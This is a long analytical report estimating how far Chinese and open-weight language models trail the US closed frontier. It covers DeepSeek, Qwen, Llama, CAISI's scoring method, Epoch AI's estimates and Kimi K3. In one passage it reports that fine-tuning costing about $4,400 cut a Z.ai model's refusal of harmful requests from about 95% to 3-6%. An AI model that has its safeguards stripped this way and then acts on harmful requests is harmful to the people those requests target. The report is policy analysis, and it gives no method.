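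The figure covers only the training DeepSeek did after it had V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. Including V3's training run brings the total to about $5.9 million, and the step from V3 to R1 accounts for 5% of that. DeepSeek first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but the cost table lists neither those trials nor salaries.

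The two main runs together took less than twelve days, on a quarter as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, so a shortage of computing power for the final runs can't have caused the delay. DeepSeek must have spent most of the 130 days finding a training method that worked, preparing questions and testing.

Anyone who came after DeepSeek could skip much of that, because the company published R1's weights, let users read its reasoning, and released small models made by training Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the Nature paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

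### Whether later advances were matched as fast

Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had produced R1 so quickly because reinforcement learning on reasoning was still cheap. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could build a reasoning model. He expected this to end soon, as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

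DeepSeek itself reached a similar conclusion. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) states that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". It attributes this to too little computation in post-training, an inefficient way of handling long texts, and weak performance on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek had raised its post-training budget to more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, about twice R1's share. But a tenth of V3's pretraining cost is only about half a million dollars, so DeepSeek may still have been spending far less than the sums Amodei had in mind.

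Training on agent tasks is slow because the model has to act in working software before a program can score the result. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each check took so long. For V3.2, it built about 25,000 coding tasks from real projects and 50,000 search tasks. V3.2's score on real software problems rose to 73.1%, just below OpenAI's GPT-5 at 74.9%, though DeepSeek had changed its test setup since R1.

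DeepSeek released V3.2 about four months after GPT-5 came out, roughly the same lag as between o1-preview and R1. V3.2 and GPT-5 had similar scores on most of DeepSeek's reasoning tests, but on one demanding test of tool use, V3.2 scored 38.0% and GPT-5 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released only weeks before V3.2, was further ahead, scoring 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam against V3.2's 25.1%.

DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, to reason at greater length. It matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro in maths and reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But on competitive programming it needed 77,000 tokens per problem to reach the rating that Gemini got with 22,000. Longer reasoning can make up for a weaker model, but it uses more chips for every answer.

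Broader measurements differ on whether open-weight models have fallen further behind the frontier since R1. *How far behind are open models* finds that they were closest around the time of R1. By mid-2026 they trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months, and it estimates four for the period since January 2026. Cloutier and colleagues find that the lag has shrunk. On their tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six, compared with eight and a half months for o1.

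Much of this disagreement depends on when DeepSeek's R1 matched o1. If it did so in January 2025, Chinese labs took at least as long to match later advances, and perhaps twice as long. If it did so only in May, they have become faster. The private tests are the better evidence, and they support the January date, so Amodei was probably right that the gap would grow, though he seems to have overestimated how much. Well over a year after his essay, the largest of these estimates was ten months, and several Chinese companies were still producing good reasoning models. In September 2026 DeepSeek compared its V4.1-Flash with Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and claimed to beat them on some tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

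The value of withheld weights may also be rising. A lab with a base model like V3 could redo R1's reasoning training in days once it had a recipe. But as developers put more computation into post-training, a follower without the finished model's weights has more work to repeat. Some of that work may be impossible to repeat without the developer's customers, however much the follower spends. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning on user feedback as a way for closed labs to pull ahead, and a competitor can't get that feedback from an announcement.

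## Llama and Qwen: what published weights have contributed

Some American companies have published model weights, so there is a record of what Chinese developers did with them. Meta offered its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023 and released Llama 2 for nearly anyone to download that July. Developers can copy such a model's design and train new weights from scratch, train the published weights further, or use the model to write training examples and grade answers. Only further training strictly requires the weights, because developers can copy a design from a published description and get outputs from a paid service.

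### Copying Llama's design

A model's design specifies which calculations the network performs and how large its layers are, but contains nothing learned from data. DeepSeek released its first general language model in November 2023, with up to 67 billion parameters. It largely followed Llama's design but trained the weights from scratch on 2 trillion tokens of Chinese and English.

The Chinese start-up 01.AI did the same with its Yi models and was criticized much more for it. A developer using the name ehartford wrote on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture except for the names of two tensors (blocks of numbers). The developer thanked 01.AI for an excellent model and asked it to use the usual names so that software written for Llama would work with Yi. The press treated this as an accusation. 01.AI replied that its design drew on public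 results from across the industry (TechNode, 2023). In February 2024, the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own open models, called this a misreading. Llama 2's design differs from the original 2017 transformer in a few ways, none of which Meta invented. Google researchers had published two of the changes, for example, and the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology had published the method for tracking word positions. Meta did not release its training data or training code, so 01.AI had to produce its own.

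01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), acknowledges that the code was based on Llama's and lists a few small changes. The larger Yi model has 34 billion parameters, and 01.AI trained it on 3.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.4 × 10^10) × (3.1 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

01.AI had to pay for all of that computation itself. The resulting model scored about as well as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then a year old. 01.AI credits Llama with reducing the work of building a model, and compatibility with Llama's software was convenient. But a detailed paper from Meta would have been nearly as useful to 01.AI as the weights.

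### Training Llama's weights further

The best-known Chinese use of the weights themselves was military. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters story, describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to gather and process intelligence, and called the result ChatBIT. They reported that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using it. In another paper, two researchers at a state aerospace company described using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare interference strategies.

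Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce it once the weights were public. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because 100,000 records are very little data compared with the trillions of tokens used to train such models. Even at 1,000 tokens per record, a generous guess, the records would equal a twenty-thousandth of Llama 2's training text. Adding so little data makes ChatBIT look unimpressive, and it also means that nearly all of the model's ability came from Meta. Training the original model took Meta about 370,000 GPU-hours, which a small research group would struggle to get.

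The researchers could have started from a Chinese model instead. Alibaba had published a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in September 2023, nine months before their paper. Without Llama, they would have lost little more than the time needed to switch. A Meta spokesperson similarly told Reuters that the role of one outdated model was irrelevant given China's investment in AI.

### Making data and grading answers

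DeepSeek used American weights more visibly in January 2025, when it published six small models alongside R1. R1 wrote most of the roughly 800,000 training examples, and DeepSeek used them to train two Llama models and four Qwen models. Guo and colleagues report these scores for two pairs of them:

| Starting weights | Parameters | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
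|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |

The Qwen versions did better in maths, even where the Llama version had more than twice as many parameters. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did better in science, perhaps because a larger model stores more facts. DeepSeek would have lost very little by using Qwen alone.

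The same experiments show how valuable a strong model is as a source of training data. When DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it scored only 47.0 on AIME. A published model is especially convenient for generating training data, because nobody can close the user's account and the user can see the probability of every possible next token as well as the finished text. But the strong model in this case, R1, was Chinese, and Alibaba likewise used its own Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of training text for Qwen3.

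### When Qwen overtook Llama

Alibaba based the design of its first Qwen models on Llama's but trained its own weights, as 01.AI did. The table shows the MMLU scores Alibaba reported for its largest models before post-training. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Qwen-72B | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 77.4 | Published, with limits for very large services |
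| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 84.2 | Published, with similar limits |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 86.1 | Published, with similar limits |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion (22 billion per token) | 36 trillion | 87.8 | Published under a permissive licence |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | 36 trillion | – | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion (95 billion per token) | – | – | Published; large providers need a commercial licence |
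| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion (71 billion per token) | – | – | Closed |

Alibaba and Meta traded the lead for most of 2024. Llama 2's largest model had scored about 69 on MMLU, well below Qwen-72B. Llama 3 moved ahead in April 2024 with 79.5, Qwen2 passed it in June, and Llama 3.1 405B retook the lead in July with 85.2. Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher in September. It had less than a fifth of the parameters and took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of what Meta had used.

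A one-point difference on one exam means little, and Alibaba had an interest in the result. But DeepSeek, which competes with both Alibaba and Meta, also found Qwen2.5 ahead of Llama in competition maths, by 54.4 to 49.0. DeepSeek's V3 then beat both models in December. So Chinese open-weight models overtook Llama between September and December 2024. Meta's final Llama models, released in April 2025, did not regain the lead.

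Llama 3.1 405B is the most informative case because its weights came out so close to the frontier. Raschka finds that it was only 71 days behind the best closed models at its release, closer than R1 (130 days) or Moonshot's Kimi K3 (95 days) would be. Yet DeepSeek pretrained V3 from scratch, and Alibaba did the same for Qwen3, which suggests that weights of that quality were not very valuable to the leading Chinese labs. Llama 3.1 405B was expensive to run, and neither lab was far enough behind to accept that expense.

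By August 2026 Alibaba was willing to publish the weights of its largest model, but it did not publish those of Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had kept most of its Max models closed. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model with published weights and that Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. Qwen4-Max came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks in Alibaba's announcement, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the others.

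### American companies on Chinese weights

By 2026, American companies were also using Chinese models. In March, Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and said it performed about as well as top OpenAI and Anthropic models for a fraction of the cost. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. The base model was Kimi K2.5. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

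Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation in April and published their findings on 20 November 2026. The report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. It gives three main examples, with figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026):

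- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system might take six months.
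- Anysphere used Kimi as the base for Composer 2, its flagship model.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The chairs found that the United States had no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year, but downloads are a poor measure of business use because hobbyists and automated systems also download models.

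The report acknowledges that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere are illustrations, so they cannot show how common the practice is. The chairs also conclude that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That claim is about distillation from closed models' outputs, and the three companies are not evidence for or against it.

The risks the chairs describe come partly from publishing the weights. According to Bot Mutiny, they cite a test in which the newest Z.ai model refused about 95% of harmful requests at first, but only 3% to 6% after further training that cost an estimated $4,400.

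Anysphere's case is also evidence of how much weights help a competent company that lacks a strong base model. It skipped pretraining a very large model and did only its own post-training, and if its comparison is fair, it ended up close to the frontier in coding. Moonshot and Alibaba already have base models, so they would gain less from a comparable American one.

### gpt-oss and Ergo

The chairs want an American open-weight programme to compete with the Chinese models. It need not help the Chinese labs much, as long as its models are no better than those the labs already have. The two most prominent recent American releases meet that condition.

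OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, uses about 5 billion of them per token and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI rated its reasoning close to that of o4-mini, a small closed model from four months earlier. In rankings at the time, it was the best American open-weight model but ranked below DeepSeek's R1-0528 and the latest Qwen3, both larger models.

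Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) puts it at 1.1 trillion parameters. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier on release, nearly twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at the time. Amazon (2026) compared the models on public benchmarks and on private tasks from its own businesses:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
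|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, coding) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE (private, software) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks, and Ergo won all three private ones. Amazon considers the private tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. That is a fair answer to concerns about memorisation, but Amazon presumably also designed Ergo for the kind of work its own businesses do. Ergo may be better for some software jobs, but Moonshot would still have little reason to replace its own weights with Ergo's.

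### Weights at the closed frontier

No American lab has published weights that matched the best closed models of the time. Chinese labs could already equal the weights that were published, or would within months. They probably gained less from those weights than they would from a model like Fable 5.2.

EleutherAI's defence of 01.AI depended on Llama's design being common knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer describe their best models in that much detail, so publishing the weights would reveal the designs too. The weights would also contain the results of post-training, which has become far more expensive since Llama 2. A lab with the weights could run the model without limit to write training data for its own next model, which it cannot easily do through a service that bans suspicious accounts.

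However, the leading Chinese labs did not use Llama 3.1 405B, the closest thing to frontier weights they have been offered, though they were about to surpass it with their own models. On Amazon's longest tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13.1. A lab that far behind might choose to use the stronger model's weights if they were published.

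## DeepSeek V4 Pro: three months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 and published its weights. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so pretraining took roughly 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as V3's. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company put itself "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. A week after the release, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind.

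The lag is the first estimate of what China loses by not having American weights, so it matters whether the lag is closer to three months or eight. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and the rest from how each side converts test scores into months.

### DeepSeek's estimate

DeepSeek's figure covers only reasoning tests. V4 Pro did better on them than GPT-5.2, which was 134 days old, and slightly worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were 64 and 50 days old. American models therefore first reached V4 Pro's level between 2 and 4.5 months earlier, so DeepSeek's own range is slightly more cautious than its data imply.

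V4 Pro's scores varied by task. It had the highest rating in competitive programming, 3206 against GPT-5.4's 3168, and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It scored well below Gemini on obscure facts (57.9% against 75.6%) and on Apex, a set of very hard maths problems (38.3% against 60.9%). In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent tasks, it performed close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

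The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's estimate as a concession that is broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. The two sides' estimates are closer than "three or eight" suggests, since the top of DeepSeek's range is only two months short of CAISI's figure.

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI uses a method from exam statistics called item response theory. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and it estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is:

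p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of success depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. The method therefore assumes that this ratio is the same on every task.

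CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. It then converted the abilities to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is 460 points:

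10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 14 times out of 15. On one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. Both figures assume that GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

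GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro, so the 460 points measure the gap to the newest American model. To work out the lag in time, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro had caught up with, which was GPT-5, released 260 days before V4 Pro.

### The tests behind the gap

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) |
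| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

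V4 Pro is far behind on three of the nine benchmarks. The first is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. In it, models have to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The second is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation keeps the version CAISI used off the internet, though some outside companies may have seen the questions. The third is a collection of hacking challenges.

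V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six tests and trailed it by one point and five points on the remaining two. Judged by those six alone, V4 Pro would have seemed about as good as Opus 4.6, which was eleven weeks old. Including the other three tests raises the estimated lag from under three months to eight months.

These benchmarks also carry a lot of weight. ARC-AGI-2 was V4 Pro's only test of abstract reasoning, and the hacking challenges were its only cyber test. Among the benchmarks V4 Pro took, each of those two has a fifth of the total weight, as much as the three maths exams combined, and PortBench has a tenth.

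The 14-to-1 ratio applies to single tasks, and averaging hides much of the difference, so the ratio may look too high even for these three. Suppose an invented benchmark is half hard tasks and half easy ones, and V4 Pro solves 10% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve 61% and 98%. The models would average 45% and 80%, very close to their actual scores on ARC-AGI-2. The ratio fits badly elsewhere, though. A model with 14 times the odds on every task should have won by more than five points on FrontierScience. A single ability score averages over large gaps on some kinds of task and small ones on others.

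### The objections to CAISI's method

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the main public criticism of CAISI's evaluation two weeks later, in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They attributed the size of the gap to the same three benchmarks. They objected that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking set and estimated the rest, that nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

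The scoring complaint is the weakest. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gave the official ARC-AGI-2 scores as about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's scores for both were about six points lower, so its scoring seems to have lowered the American models' results too, and it can't explain a gap of 33 points.

Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI tests agents. It runs every model in the same simple program, with basic tools and a fixed token budget, whereas programmers use coding tools such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in such tools. Brand and Lambert note that simple set-ups make porting software look impossible for AI, although a model-assisted rewrite of the programming tool Bun had just changed a million lines of code. Better tools would presumably raise GPT-5.5's score as well, so this objection makes the size of the gap less certain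 but does not show that CAISI overstated it. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

CAISI had already addressed some of these points in its evaluation. It disclosed the estimated score and the difference in scoring. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. It also kept the tools and budgets identical to make the scores comparable. These steps don't settle how much weight three tests should have.

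In its next evaluation, in July 2026, CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. That gap is two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but some of the difference probably comes from a change in tests. On the seven science, maths and software benchmarks used for both models, their scores were within about two points, and on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower, 41.7% against 43.8%. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking challenges, and the published results no longer included ARC-AGI-2. Set-up also affected the results, as GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

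### Chinese against American, open against closed

Other estimates differ partly because they compare different groups of models.

| Source | Period or date | How it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese against US models** | | | |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Average over all days | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | April 2026 | V4 Pro on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI on V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nearest earlier US model | About 8 months |
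| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Nearest earlier US model | About 6 months |
| **Open against closed models** | | | |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Average over all days | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Mid-2026 | When an open model reaches a score | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | From one release to the other | 4.8 and 6 months |
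| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

The two comparisons now give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, but they used to differ more. When *How far behind are open models* repeats its analysis with only Chinese open models, the gaps since Llama 3.1 barely change, but the earlier ones are notably larger. Epoch AI's 14-month maximum also comes from that earlier period. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

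Epoch AI found that, over almost the same years, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and open models trailed closed ones by three. Part of the difference comes from Meta's Llama models, which are open but American, so quoting the three-month figure as China's lag would credit Chinese labs with Meta's work. The lags of Chinese models and open models could diverge again, since Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is Chinese but closed and Amazon's Ergo is open but American.

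### Points and dates

Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Like CAISI's scale, it combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, even when the models were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model was on average 8 ECI points below the best closed one. Epoch AI has also estimated that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take:

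8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

But Epoch AI puts the average lag over the same period at four months. For each day, it takes the best open model and counts back to the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations, it counts as having caught up.

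That rule is lenient because an open model that is probably worse than a closed one can still count as level with it. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six, close to the seven months from the points. Six months is the better figure for a follower's actual progress. Four months is the shortest lag that the data don't clearly rule out.

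The frontier also moves in jumps, which affect the two measures differently. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 153 days earlier. The leading closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or nearly seven months. The lag in dates grew by only three days, because it doesn't depend on how far ahead the leaders are now.

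Even one score on one test can give two lags. *How far behind are open models* sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model an open one crosses each of them. V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2. A reader estimated in the comments, and one of the study's authors agreed, that closed models had first reached the highest thresholds it crossed about five months earlier, and the lower ones eight or nine months earlier. Only the five months are V4 Pro's own lag, because the longer times measure how long open models as a group took to match the lower scores.

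### Release days and other days

A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days. If a new best open model came out every 90 days, always 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 days at each release to 154 just before the next, with an average of 64 + 90/2 = 109 days. Measuring only on release days would therefore put the lag at about two months, when the average is closer to four.

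Epoch AI averages the lag over all days, while Cloutier and colleagues and *How far behind are open models* measure it from one release to the next. Raschka gives both kinds of figure. His 64 days and Epoch AI's four months could therefore describe much the same situation, and they don't show that the lag halved between May and November.

Cloutier and colleagues add the choice of when to change tests. They argue that each benchmark belongs to an era, because developers train for it until every good model scores near the top. They therefore use separate tests for early chatbots, reasoning models and agents, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. That time has roughly halved with each era, but there are only three eras, and the result depends on which model they choose as the start of each.

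### Why public tests flatter followers

Developers can train for a public benchmark by building practice tasks that closely resemble it, and some of its questions and answers may also end up in the training data by accident. A follower has an extra advantage because, by the time it trains its model, it knows which tests customers and journalists will look at.

*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market that further helps labs that are behind. Leading American labs pay very high prices for new training environments, in which a model practises a kind of work and a program scores the result. Labs that follow, many of them Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese labs to keep up on a benchmark as long as it resembles tasks for which they can buy environments. He thinks they focus slightly more on benchmarks than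 the American labs do, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to this, since their models are strong in everyday use too.

The evidence from private benchmarks supports him. *How far behind are open models* uses about 110 measurements from nine public and eight private benchmarks, and finds that the lag is nearly twice as long on the private ones. DeepSeek's estimate for V4 Pro matches the study's result for public benchmarks, and CAISI's matches its result for private ones. This is what we would expect if both were measuring correctly but using different kinds of benchmark.

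The private figure could still be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own servers. Some private tests are also less private for American labs. OpenAI paid for the maths benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and companies with closed models receive the ARC-AGI questions whenever someone tests their models.

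Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may also understate the gap, partly because results on private tests are weaker and American labs don't always release their best models. Private tests are the better guide to the value of withheld weights, because a government that obtained a frontier model would want it for problems that nobody had turned into a benchmark. That favours CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro over DeepSeek's three, but so much depends on three tests that six months would not be surprising.

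### CAISI's independence

PortBench is private, so the public has to trust CAISI's results on it, and CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer. Its September 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models came out with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates", in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.)

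The dispute over CAISI's independence grew in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again.

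The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared in July, so the pause was not complete. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned that month, as Representative Ro Khanna noted in an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer reported on censorship in Chinese models. As recently as December 2025, it had found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

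These complaints are about who runs CAISI and what it may publish, not about V4 Pro's scores. CAISI has also published findings unfavorable to American companies. It found that V4 Pro cost less to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, and it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. These findings make it unlikely that CAISI adjusted V4 Pro's score for political reasons.

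The halt in publishing hurts later comparisons more. Raschka's 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from a different index, and without a PortBench score for the model, outsiders can't tell how much of the apparent improvement since V4 Pro would also appear on a test Moonshot has never seen.

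## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: close on general tests, further behind on cyber tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and a further-trained version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. On general tests, both came closer to the US frontier than DeepSeek's V4 Pro had in April. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said K3 had caught up with models that had been at the frontier only weeks before. A week after K3 came out, British and American government testers reported that it was well behind the best US models at hacking. The risk that a model could be used for hacking is one of the main reasons people give for withholding weights.

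### Design, computing power and price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. For each token it uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 50 billion parameters according to an estimate in *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. That is under 2% of the model, compared with 5.5% for V3.

Moonshot AI says in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that training K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as training Kimi K2, its July 2025 model. It credits the gain to K3's sparser mixture of experts, better data and training recipes, and two changes to the network.

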